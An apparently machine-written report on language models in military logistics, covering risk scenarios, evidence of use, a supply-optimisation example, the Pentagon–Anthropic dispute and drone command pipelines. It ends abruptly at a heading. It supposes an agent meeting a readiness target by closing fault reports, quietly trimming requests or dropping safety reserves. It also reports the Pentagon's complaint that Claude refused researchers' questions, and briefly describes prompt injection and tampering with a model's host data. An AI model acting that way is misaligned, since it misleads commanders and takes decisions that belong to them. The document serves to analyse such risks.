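# Language models in military logistics: drone control, supply-chain mapping and attacks on the systems that run them

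## Military logistics, language models and three risk scenarios

Military logistics is the work of moving armed forces, maintaining their equipment, and buying, storing and delivering their fuel, food, ammunition and spare parts. Staff officers do much of this with documents such as stock lists, requests, timetables, contracts and fault reports. That makes logistics an obvious place to try large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, and armed forces have started to do so. The same models, or close relatives of them, are also available to people who want to stop military supplies from arriving.

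Official definitions of military logistics differ in scope. NATO (2012) counted design, development and acquisition as logistics. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Sustainment of Operations* (2025) has a narrower list (supply, movement, maintenance and services) and treats contracting as a separate function. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023) lists seven core functions, including contracting, engineering and health services. The wider definition, which includes buying, is more useful here because ordering too little fuel and sending it to the wrong depot can both leave a unit without any.

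The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimate that commercial capabilities may make up half or more of the logistics force in an operation, and that reliance on contracted personnel may reach 80 per cent in long stabilisation missions. Some of the records of who is sending what to whom are therefore stored on computers belonging to hauliers, ports and railways.

Military logistics is worth attacking because fuel trucks are easier to stop than tanks, and tanks can't move without fuel. A US statute, reproduced by FindLaw, defines a "contested logistics environment" as a conflict with an adversary who directly targets logistics operations, facilities and activities at home, abroad or in transit. Walton College's *Contested Logistics* quotes General Randall Reed of US Transportation Command, who describes his command as "fighting to move, instead of moving to fight".

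An enemy may be more interested in stealing information from a logistics system than in damaging it. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and agencies of ten allied countries, describes how a unit of Russian military intelligence targeted dozens of organisations in thirteen countries, many of which were involved in sending aid to Ukraine. Once inside a network, the unit looked for accounts that held shipping manifests and train schedules, which gave the sender, recipient, route, container numbers and contents of shipments. It also probably used cameras near border crossings, military sites and rail stations to track the shipments. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, Ukraine accounted for 81 per cent of the attempts and Romania for about 10 per cent. A language model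 that plans deliveries needs much the same information, and its operators will tend to gather it in one place.

### Models, agents, harnesses and autopilots

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. In *Large Language Models and International Security*, Puscas describes how developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text, mostly from the public internet, through a neural network and adjust the network until it predicts the next word or fragment well. Then they fine-tune it on smaller, chosen data, such as example instructions with good answers, and on human rankings of the model's own replies. The resulting numbers in the network are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy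 of them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download it and use it without the developer being able to see how.

This procedure does not check what the model writes against the actual stock in a warehouse, so the model may produce a part number that has the right format but belongs to no part. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations, and fine-tuning makes them rarer without eliminating them.

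A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model running in a loop with software tools. Suppose an officer asks an agent how many days of water a depot holds. The model writes a request to look up the stock, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the query and returns the result. The model then requests the daily consumption, divides the stock by it and answers. The people who build the harness decide which tools the model can call, what instructions it starts from and what it may do without approval. A careful builder adds a validator, which is ordinary software that checks each proposed plan or command against fixed limits, such as the load a truck can carry, before it takes effect.

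People can easily overestimate how much of the work the model itself does in such an arrangement. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and got a list that included route planning, stock control and maintenance schedules. That is weak evidence, since it comes from asking a model, and one that is now old, what models are good for. Johansson and Riihonen themselves doubted that a language model adds much to existing inventory software, and thought that one would need to work through other tools to be useful in logistics at all.

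An autopilot is the onboard software that keeps a drone stable and flies it to given points, correcting the motors many times a second. Autopilots are much older than language models and don't contain one. In news stories about an AI "flying" a drone, a language model may have picked the destination while an autopilot did all the flying. Speed is one reason for this division. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that reasoning models running on hardware a drone can carry take far longer to make a decision than a battlefield would allow.

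### Scenario A: a force's own model goes wrong

This scenario and the next two are invented. In each, people are harmed only if every step succeeds.

A brigade's supply officer asks the brigade's agent for a week's fuel plan. One battalion has requested fuel in US gallons and the others in litres, but the agent treats every figure as litres. The plan is neat and well argued, and the officer, who has approved forty like it, approves this one. The battalion receives about a quarter of the fuel it asked for.

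For that to matter, the model has to make the mistake, the validator and the officer both have to miss it, the trucks have to leave, and the battalion must have no reserve that lasts until someone corrects the delivery. A check for overloaded trucks would miss the mistake because these trucks are too empty. The model will often start from poor material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff themselves call the existing logistics tools "flawed and incomplete". One good plan also doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. When Johansson and Riihonen put the same question to Copilot on another day, they got a different list, for no reason they could see.

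A model may also misbehave, which is more serious than plain error. Misbehaving here means doing something its operators did not want while carrying out their instruction. If an officer tells an agent to keep 90 per cent of the vehicles serviceable, and the harness lets it edit the maintenance records, the agent could close open fault reports instead of ordering parts. This is harder to catch than the error with the gallons, because the officer would look for the problem in the records that the agent has changed.

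Language models pose a risk even when they only summarise. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) warns that a hallucination in a wartime summary may be catastrophic if senior commanders base decisions on it. The models of 2024 are obsolete, but the warning still applies, because the danger depends on how much a busy reader trusts a summary and only partly on how good the summaries usually are.

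### Scenario B: a hostile user employs a model

In one scenario, a small armed group has a dozen commercial quadcopters but only one competent pilot. It downloads an open-weight model, hoping it will direct the other eleven aircraft to a fuel depot. The group needs a model that will follow its instructions, a working link from the model to the autopilots, navigation that survives satellite jamming, and a reliable way to recognize the depot. It also has to get the aircraft past the depot's guards, and a model may not help with that. Professionals have not managed to do all this without pilots either. According to Steckler, all the unmanned systems in the war in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and often a crew.

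In the other version of the scenario, which involves no aircraft, an analyst in a hostile intelligence service gives an agent a pile of company filings and trade news and asks who makes a certain missile part. The agent names one small foundry. For the answer to be useful, the link between the foundry and the missile has to be real, and a language model may get it wrong. The foundry also has to be a chokepoint, meaning a supplier whose loss stops many products because nothing can replace it quickly. The service then needs a way to halt the foundry's work for longer than the buyer's stocks last. An agent may well help to find the foundry, but shutting it down still takes sabotage or economic pressure, with the usual difficulties.

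### Scenario C: someone attacks the host system

The host system is the set of computers, networks, accounts and buildings that store and run a model. Suppose a division uses a model in a rented data centre to plan a river crossing, and an intruder gains control of an administrator's account a month beforehand. The intruder could shut down the service on the night of the crossing, or alter the bridge records that the model reads so that the plan sends heavy vehicles over a bridge that cannot carry them. The intruder could also steal copies of the model's weights and the stored plans.

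All three scenarios require the intruder to get into the system, but the later steps differ. An outage has to come at the right time and hit a staff that can no longer plan without the model. Secrecy hardly matters in this case, since everybody notices an outage. To mislead the staff with a false record, the intruder has to stay hidden until the vehicles are moving, and the record has to change the plan. The deception fails if an engineer goes to look at the bridge. To steal data, the intruder has to copy it out unnoticed. Stolen plans lose their value as soon as the division changes them, while stolen model weights stay valuable for longer.

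An attacker may not need the account. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* also discusses prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model reads and treats as an instruction. A model with access to classified files could leak them that way.

The scenarios overlap. An officer who sees a wrong fuel figure on a screen can't tell whether the model misread it or an intruder planted it, and the intruder may also have had a model's help. This may be why Brent Ingraham, the US Army's acquisition chief, stressed the "trust and validity" of data at a June 2026 conference covered in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026). His colleague Robert Mantz wanted AI planning tools that show commanders whether their supplies allow the next move. That information would be useful to commanders, so an adversary would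 have reason to falsify it.

The arithmetic of chains is simple. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p assumes that the earlier steps have already succeeded. Five steps at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent. The proviso about earlier steps deserves attention, because an officer who knows that a validator has passed a plan may read it less carefully, and then two checks are worth little more than one. Repetition also eats away at the comfort of a long chain. An attacker who can make three independent attempts at that 33 per cent succeeds at least once about 70 per cent of the time. In scenario A the force supplies the repetition itself: if one daily plan in a thousand does harm, the chance of at least one harmful plan in a year is about 31 per cent. (These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured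 them.)

### What "supply chain" means

The phrase "supply chain" has three senses in this field, and headline writers often mix them up. Usually it means the organisations through which goods pass. The US Department of Defense counts weapon contractors, manufacturers, depots, repair shops and transport networks with hired carriers as part of its supply chain. The foundry in scenario B is part of a supply chain in this sense.

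Programmers also use "supply chain" for the components from which they build a system: code libraries, datasets and, if the system uses a language model, weights that somebody else trained. "Software supply chain" is the clearer term for these components. They can be compromised even when an army's supply of physical goods, such as tyres, is secure. An attacker can bring about scenario C by tampering with one of them.

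US law allows the Pentagon to label a company a "supply chain risk", and in early 2026 it applied that label to Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) traces the dispute to terms of use: the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic called the designation unprecedented for an American company and "historically reserved for US adversaries".

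The court rulings since then look contradictory because they concern two designations made under different statutes. In April, an appeals panel in Washington declined to suspend one of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In late August, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in the other case, and Axios expected the government to appeal. In early September, the Pentagon's Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Whatever the courts decide, the label doesn't measure how often Claude makes mistakes in logistics tasks such as fuel planning.

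### The ladder of evidence

Claims about military AI vary a great deal in what stands behind them. From strongest to weakest, the evidence is:

1. documented use in the field, by a force or by an attacker
2. a test on real hardware
3. a test in simulation
4. an assertion by a vendor or an official

The gap between hardware and simulation matters. Steckler notes that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on the small computers a drone can carry than their laboratory versions do. He says that systems combining camera images with language-based reasoning, which a drone would need for difficult judgements, are largely limited to simulations and demonstrations.

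Each claim is placed on the ladder separately, so claims about one system can sit on different rungs. The use of Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, in the US campaign in Iran is field evidence. Steckler also reports an official's claim that Maven processed fewer than a hundred targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Claude was added. Those figures are an assertion, and they count the targets processed without showing how many were correct.

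Evidence of field use, the top rung, shows that somebody used a tool but does not show that the tool helped. Steckler, for example, finds that faster targeting in Iran has not brought strategic success. The public record of hostile users is also skewed, because it mainly contains those who were caught.

### Capability and uplift

A capability score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, such as the share of routes it plans correctly. Someone worried about scenario B wants a different quantity, uplift, which is how much more a person or group achieves with the model than without it:

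uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

The second term is the baseline, and people tend to set it too low. A group without the model still has search engines, manuals, existing software and perhaps a hired expert. If planners with ordinary routing software find a good route 92 times in 100, and 93 times with a model's help, the uplift is one percentage point, even if the model alone finds one 90 times in 100. A model's score can also understate the uplift. A model that is right only 40 per cent of the time may help a great deal if its user can quickly recognise the good answers.

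A model's effect on overall risk also depends on the other steps in the chain. If a model raises a group's chance of success at one step from 50 to 90 per cent, and the remaining steps together succeed once in a hundred tries, the group's overall chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. That is nearly double but still under one per cent, and how much the increase matters depends on how bad the outcome would be and how many groups are trying.

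Some comparisons with and without the technology exist, but few involve language models. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by CSIS, a Washington research institute, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is the right kind of evidence, and the effect is very large. However, the estimate is for guidance software on the drone, not a language model, and the precision of the strikes remains low.

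The baseline for espionage against logistics firms is already high. The Russian unit in the NSA advisory was targeting cameras by March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and the agencies describe its techniques as previously disclosed. A model might make a team that can already read shipping manifests somewhat faster, but it might give much more help to a group that has never got into a shipping company's network, even though the model's score is the same in both cases.

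## Planning and ordering supplies with a language model

### What is in use

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a web portail through which its staff can use commercial language models, and promised access to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is allowed to hold sensitive material but not classified material. The Pentagon wants staff to use its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave travel forms as an example.

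Copilot gave Johansson and Riihonen a long list of logistics uses, but when they pressed it, it narrowed the list to analysing text, answering questions and drafting documents. It also did well when they gave it a handbook and a mission report to summarise. Newer models can do far more, but a supply staff still handles a great deal of text, so these modest uses may be the right place to start.

Some users of GenAI.mil get little more than a chat window. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an anonymous official's complaint that the portal has no API (which lets other software call a model), and that users can't build agents on it or connect it to their email. The same official pays for Claude at home and claims to finish in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, though this is one person's estimate of their own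 productivity. The limits may also vary between units, since a photograph in the article shows the portal's task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. An officer without these connections has to copy stock figures into the chat and copy the answer out again, risking a wrong digit each time.

The best-known use of language models on classified networks is in Palantir's Maven Smart System. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which retells a BBC investigation, reports that analysts went through satellite images and drone footage in Maven. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped pick out possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Some US allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven. Because this is intelligence work, it shows little about how well a model can order supplies such as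 fuel.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that planning a thousand strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. He is selling the product, and his figures cover only speed. CBS also asked him about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 123 children by Bloomberg's count. Bloomberg had reported that military staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputed this and thought human error was likely, but deferred to the unpublished final report.

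NATO's research organisation has moved more cautiously. According to Johansson and Riihonen, its IST-207 group tracks commercial models and looks for military uses, while watching for hallucination and political bias.

Counting the people with access to a model is much easier than measuring what they gain from it. In 2025 the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that fewer than 50,000 of its three million people used any AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The number has probably risen considerably since then, partly because managers insist that staff use AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not submit work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Such a rule increases usage whether or not it improves the work.

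Steckler concludes that military use of AI is growing but is still far from transformative. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including culture, bureaucracy, testing and the difficulty of connecting new tools to old systems. He considers software easier to build and spread than autonomous drones, but says it runs into many of the same obstacles. To illustrate the usual pace of change, he cites the Army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace.

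### From a request to an order

Suppose three units have asked for supplies and an officer has to turn their messages into truck movements. The work goes roughly like this:

1. **Read the request.** Messages arrive as forms, emails and remarks at the bottom of other messages. Somebody has to extract the item, the quantity, the unit of measurement, the place and the deadline. A language model is well suited to this.
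2. **Gather stocks and routes.** The harness looks up what each depot holds and how long each road takes. The numbers should go straight from the database into the calculation, because a model that retypes 40 may type 400.
3. **State the constraints.** Every limit, such as a depot's stock or a bridge's capacity, becomes a line of mathematics. The model can write these lines.
4. **Compute a plan.** An optimiser does this. It is ordinary software that searches for the cheapest plan within the stated limits.
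5. **Check it.** A validator compares the plan with the limits, and an officer reads it.
6. **Issue the orders.** The model can draft these from the finished plan. The harness should then compare the tonnages in the draft with those in the plan before anything goes out.

Looking up the stocks is difficult unless somebody has recorded them properly. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for delivering trusted AI, who said in 2024 that the Army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Steckler adds that the US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. An enemy may also try to corrupt the data. China reportedly trains soldiers to do this as part of "counter-AI warfare".

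### An example with two depots

Depot A holds 60 tonnes and depot B holds 40. Units 1, 2 and 3 need 30, 30 and 40 tonnes. Each tonne takes this many truck-hours to deliver:

| | Unit 1 (needs 30 t) | Unit 2 (needs 30 t) | Unit 3 (needs 40 t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot A (60 t) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Depot B (40 t) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The depots can't supply every unit from the one nearest to it. Unit 1 is nearest to A, and units 2 and 3 are nearest to B, so B would have to send out 70 tonnes, but it has 40. This plan would take 250 truck-hours, less than any workable plan, so someone who compared plans by truck-hours alone would choose it.

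To hand the problem to an optimiser, write A1 for the tonnes that go from depot A to unit 1, and so on. The optimiser has to minimise

2·A1 + 4·A2 + 5·A3 + 3·B1 + 1·B2 + 4·B3

subject to

- A1 + A2 + A3 ≤ 60 and B1 + B2 + B3 ≤ 40 (no depot sends more than it holds)
- A1 + B1 = 30, A2 + B2 = 30 and A3 + B3 = 40 (each unit gets what it needs)
- no quantity below zero.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. The units need 100 tonnes and the depots hold 100, so both depots will end up empty. If A could supply every unit, the deliveries would take 380 truck-hours. Each tonne sent from B instead saves 3 truck-hours at unit 2 and 1 at unit 3, but adds 1 at unit 1. The best use of B's 40 tonnes is therefore to send 30 to unit 2, which saves 90 truck-hours, and 10 to unit 3, which saves another 10. This reduces the total to 280 truck-hours. Depot A sends 30 tonnes to unit 1 and 30 tonnes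 to unit 3.

A hurried planner might instead repair the failed plan by giving all of B's stock to unit 3, which needs the most, and supplying the other two units from A. This takes 340 truck-hours, 60 more than necessary. No depot runs short and every unit gets its tonnage, so a validator would pass the plan, since it can't check whether a better one exists.

A current model can solve a problem this small unaided, and it can write a program for a bigger one. An optimiser is still useful because, for problems of this type, it can prove that no cheaper plan exists. With 50 depots and 500 units there are 25,000 possible deliveries, and an officer has no practical way to check a model's claim that its plan is the cheapest. Real problems are messier because trucks come in whole numbers and drivers need rest. The optimiser may then have to stop at a plan that it can only prove is within a few per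 cent of the best, but this is still a guarantee that a model's written argument can't provide.

However, the optimiser doesn't check whether the problem it is given is correct. Suppose unit 3's message mentions that, since the rain, the road from depot A can take only 20 tonnes a day, and the supplies have to arrive today. The best plan now takes 300 truck-hours: A sends 30, 10 and 20 tonnes to the three units, and B sends 20 tonnes each to units 2 and 3. If the model omits the road limit, the optimiser will return the old 280-truck-hour plan, which sends 30 tonnes along that road. A validator that works from the model's own list of constraints will approve it. It would also approve a plan based on the agent's error in scenario A, where it read gallons as litres. An officer with ten minutes to spare should therefore compare the list of constraints with the original messages, which will catch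 more errors than rereading the finished plan.

Shortages also need a person, because somebody has to decide who goes short. If unit 3 asks for 50 tonnes instead of 40, the optimiser will report that no plan exists. A model instructed to produce a plan might then trim one of the requests until everything fits. That decision belongs to a commander, who might not notice the change. The harness should prevent this by stopping when the optimiser finds no plan and by refusing any change to the requested amounts without an officer's approval.

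### Human plans against machine plans

In 2025 the US Air Force had human and machine planners compete in Las Vegas in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The problems came from air combat, but as in supply planning, the planner gets a task, resources and limits, and has to produce a plan that works. After the first round in the spring, an Air Force colonel said that machine support had dramatically cut decision times and improved the decisions, as Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

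In the summer round, DASH-2, planners had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Seven teams of developers, six of them from industry, watched crews at work and built tools for them in two weeks. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all ten would have worked. One kind of mistake, he said, was choosing a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud.

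The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave a more enthusiastic account in its official release. It said that the software's accuracy was on a par with the humans', and that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each of the some 300 solutions to a single problem would need five hours, so other software has to narrow them down, and the quality of the result depends on that software too. The release also mentions a tool whose share of valid recommendations would have risen from 70 per cent to more than 90 after one change to its algorithm. This is an encouraging sign that developers can improve such tools quickly, but it also means that a single flaw was making at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid.

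In DASH-3, held in the autumn, planners from the US, Canada and Britain worked on harder problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the humans took around 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 per cent of those plans were workable. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable.

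The software did outperform the human planners, but several features of the experiment widened the gap. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, described most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software could store but the humans had to remember under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also cleaned all the data and reworked the spreadsheets and narratives beforehand so that its program could read them.

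Comparing the best of seven tools with the humans as a group is also problematic, because the top tool will look good partly through luck, and a force that buys one has to choose it before it knows the results. The public account gives no figures for the other six. It also doesn't separate the planning done by a language model from the planning done by conventional software, so it is unclear how far the results are evidence about language models.

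Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which fits the careful preparation of the data. A participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing candidate plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. An organiser introduced weather manually by announcing that an airfield had closed. As evidence, the experiment counts as a fairly good simulation.

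The speed advantage probably carries over to supply. The difference in quality may be smaller for routine deliveries, because experienced supply officers working on familiar problems with their existing software would do better than a tired airman with 20 pages of notes. It could be larger when a port closes and every delivery has to change at once. A fair test would give both groups the same messy requests and count the time spent preparing data and checking plans, as well as the seconds spent generating them. Checking time matters because even a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time produces about one bad plan in 33, and somebody has to find it. The test would also have to record which units ran out of supplies.

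### When the model's supplier drops out

An army that plans with a language model depends on the model's provider. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2026, when it ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Anthropic had been the first advanced AI company whose tools the government used for classified work, and Claude was deeply embedded in Maven.

The Pentagon's case is essentially about reliability of supply. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints remarks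 Emil Michael made on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers.

Anthropic says the government punished it for publicly defending its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California agreed. She called the designation before her "illegal and baseless" and found that it was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

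A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the one in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore concluded that the Act does not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that both statutes required it.

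Some of the technical evidence was thin. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also counted the refusals against the company, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The worry is still reasonable for logistics, since a refusal for any reason can leave a planner without a plan, but it applies to any supplier whose terms or training limit what the product will do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point and suggests that the government could use the ruling against other American companies.

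On 27 February, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. In September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". But sources told the BBC that the department was still using Claude around the end of September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon stated that it had stopped using Claude.

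Both accounts could be partly true, if Maven offered the new models early and some of its users carried on with the old one. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar said in October the replacement had no operational impact. He and Michael both had reasons to describe a smooth change, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. The missed deadline is stronger evidence that the change was difficult. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that it shows such tools are "not just plug and play".

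Developers write a harness's instructions to suit how a particular model behaves, and a new model may format its requests to the stock database or interpret an ambiguous message differently. The new model also needs security approval, and the staff have to learn where it goes wrong. The division of labour in the depot example makes replacing the model easier. If the model only writes the problem as a list of constraints and an optimiser solves it, the staff can give the new model a few hundred old requests and compare its lists with the ones they know to be right. The optimiser, the validator and the stock database stay as they are, whereas a force that lets the model do everything has to test everything again.

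Michael himself called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, quite apart from the quarrel with Anthropic. According to Sankar, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael says that Maven's users prefer ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than either, but he gave no measurements. Having several suppliers protects a force against losing one of them, provided that it has already tested the others on its own work. However, a planner who reaches all of the models through one platform loses all of them when the platform fails. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the force's own computers, though somebody still has to maintain the computers. Sankar favours letting institutions switch between models and hold the weights themselves where they need to, which is also what Palantir's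 business depends on.

The dispute was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force. A haulage contractor whose planning software runs on Claude isn't automatically required to remove it, but must do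 so if a Pentagon contracting officer orders it in writing.

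## Turning an order into drone commands

When a language model plans a drone delivery, the software between the model and the motors has to catch the mistakes that a truck driver would have called the depot about. Armed forces are still interested in using language models this way because operating drones takes a lot of people. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a drone today needs at least one trained operator, who steers it by remote control during all but the most basic tasks. If one person could speak or type an order to ten drones, the other nine operators could, in principle, do something else.

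### One order, from voice to delivery

Suppose a supply sergeant says, "Get forty kilos of water to the post by fourteen hundred." The post is 9 km away. The sergeant has two drones, and each can carry 10 kg for up to 24 km at 36 km/h. The unit keeps 20 per cent of that range in reserve, and a battery swap takes ten minutes.

If the order is spoken, speech recognition first turns it into text. "Forty" sounds like "fourteen", and if the software writes "14 kilos" instead of "40 kilos", the rest of the system will plan one trip per drone, each carrying 7 kg. That plan is safe, but it leaves the post 26 kg short.

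A language model then uses the text to fill in the item, the amount, the destination and the deadline. The text doesn't contain everything the model needs. There may be two posts in the area, and 14:00 may be local time or UTC, which armed forces often use for planning. The harness should let the model ask the sergeant about these gaps, because a model that has to fill in every field will guess.

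Next comes the mission plan. Forty kilos makes four loads, so each drone flies twice. With the reserve set aside, a drone can use 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 km of its range, and the round trip is 18 km. A drone covers 9 km in 15 minutes, which gives this timetable:

| | Minutes after first departure | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Both drones leave | 0 | 13:05 |
| First 20 kg arrives | 15 | 13:20 |
| Drones return | 30 | 13:35 |
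| Drones leave with fresh batteries | 40 | 13:45 |
| Second 20 kg arrives | 55 | 14:00 |

The drones therefore have to leave by 13:05, or earlier if unloading takes any time.

Both current models and ordinary planning software can do these sums, but the validator should repeat them. Suppose the route has to go around a closed area, which adds 2 km each way. The round trip is now 22 km, and the validator must reject it. A model could easily propose this plan, since 22 km is less than the 24 km on the drone's data sheet and giving up the reserve is the simplest way to carry out the order. The reserve therefore belongs in the validator's own settings, where the model can't change it. The drones can still deliver the water if they leave by 12:45 and somebody at the post has charged batteries, because each 11 km leg then starts with a fresh battery. Otherwise, a truck has to deliver it.

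Even the original plan is more fragile than it looks. If the data sheet gives the range in still air, and the drone keeps flying at 10 metres per second through the air, a wind of w metres per second along the route stretches the round trip to the equivalent of

18 / (1 − (w/10)²) km

because the drone spends more time flying into the wind than flying with it. A light breeze of 2.5 m/s brings this to 19.2 km, which uses up the whole margin above the reserve. At 5 m/s it is 24 km, and the drone gets home with an empty battery. A validator that only measures distance on a map would approve both flights.

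The sergeant then approves the plan. The law may require a person's approval for some missions, but this one also needs the sergeant's because only the sergeant knows what the order was supposed to be. The mishearing would be hard to spot in a screen full of coordinates, but the sergeant would notice it at once in a line such as "14 kg of water to the northern post, arriving at 13:20".

The autopilot receives the approved plan as a list of points, heights and speeds. During the flight, it sends back the drone's position and battery level, which a model or simpler software can use to write the status report. These data may show that the drone reached the post but not that it released the water. The report also has to distinguish a finished flight from a finished mission, because only 20 of the 40 kg have arrived after the first pair of flights.

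### Why the autopilot does the flying

If a language model takes two seconds to reply, a drone flying at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) travels 20 metres before the answer arrives, and the answer fits the drone's earlier position. This hardly matters high above open fields, but among trees or power lines the drone may already have hit something.

Balancing a drone is harder than steering it. When an autopilot corrects the motors 100 times a second, the drone moves 10 centimetres between corrections. A model that replied every two seconds would miss 199 of every 200 corrections, and the drone would tip over while waiting.

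Faster models help only partly, because balancing depends on the slowest reply. A model that usually answers in a fifth of a second but sometimes takes three seconds can choose the next waypoint, but it can't keep a drone level. Radio links also fail. A drone that loses contact for four minutes flies 2.4 km, so it needs enough instructions on board to finish its route or come home. Running the model on the drone would remove the need for a radio link, but it would bring back the delays that Steckler found on small onboard computers.

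The safety checks needn't add much delay. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, cite the SINT Protocol, which checks a model's commands before they reach a machine. It checks 99 per cent of them in no more than 5.1 milliseconds each. A drone at 10 m/s flies about 5 centimetres in that time.

### Three places to put the model

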